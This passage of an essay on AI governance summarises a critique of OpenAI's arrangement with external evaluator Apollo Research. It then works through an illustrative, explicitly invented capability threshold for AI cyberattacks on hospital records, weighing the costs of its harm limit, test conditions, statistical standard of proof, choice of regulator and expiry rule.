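thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence for a conclusion, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. This is real scrutiny, but the assessors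 cannot overrule OpenAI's verdict.

### "Powerful enough to cause catastrophe", redrafted

The following criterion illustrates what a complete draft has to contain. Its numbers are invented, and no regulator or company has proposed it.

> No developer may release an AI model that can disable the network of a company storing patient records for 200 hospitals, either alone or with the help of one person who has no hacking experience. This rule is meant to guard against a cyberattack that kills more than 1,000 people. Testers must give the model internet access, standard hacking software and $10,000 of computing per attempt, but no passwords or source code, and must use a version trained not to refuse. The model counts as able to do this unless tests show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% of attempts succeed. The national regulator decides whether the model has this ability, using the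 combined results of two teams that the developer did not choose. If it does, the regulator may still allow release if it is satisfied with the safeguards. This rule expires after twelve months unless the regulator renews it.

The five teams would now have fewer reasons to disagree about the case files. They would no longer count success with a stolen password as evidence, but they would count success by a version trained not to refuse. The model that succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts would count as over the threshold. The model that failed all ten would too, because ten failures are too few to show that it is below the threshold.

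Each clause has a cost.

The limit of 1,000 deaths leaves out purely financial disasters, smaller attacks and harm that builds up slowly. The amount of harm an ability would cause is also an estimate. In the earlier hospital example, 60 people died across eleven hospitals. At that rate, an attack on 200 hospitals would kill about 1,090. If hospitals kept good paper backups, the same attack might kill far fewer people, and the criterion would restrict a model without enough reason.

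**Ability.** Naming one attack makes the criterion testable, but a model that could shut down a power grid but not a records company would fall below the threshold. A regulator would need a separate criterion for each serious path to harm. It would also have to build new test networks regularly, because developers could train their models on the old ones. Allowing the model one inexperienced helper covers a common kind of misuse but leaves out teams of professional hackers.

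If the test assumes a fixed budget, it becomes more demanding every year even if nobody changes the wording, because the same money buys more computing. Excluding passwords from the assumed access keeps the test from being trivial, but real attackers do buy them.

**Standard of proof.** If testers allow no successes, they need 59 attempts to clear a model, at a computing cost of $590,000. A model with a true success rate of 1%, well below the limit, would still have a 45% chance of succeeding at least once and being held back. With 181 attempts, testers could allow up to four successes with the same confidence. This would cut the chance of wrongly holding back that model to about 4%, but raise the computing cost to $1.81 million. Testers must fix the number of attempts in advance, because otherwise a developer could keep asking for more until the model was cleared.

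A regulator deciding whether a model is safe has less reason than the developer to say yes, but it also knows less about the model and needs expert staff who could earn more at an AI company. Even within a fixed rule, deciding whether to accept safeguards takes judgment, and most of the lobbying would probably target that decision. Publishing the reasons for each decision would make favouritism easier to spot, although some of the evidence would have to stay secret because it could help attackers.

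If the threshold expires automatically on its review date, the regulator has to look at the numbers again, but there will be no threshold if the regulator is late or politically blocked. The alternative is to keep the old threshold in force until someone replaces it. That avoids the gap, but developers and testers may spend years working to a threshold that everyone knows is wrong.
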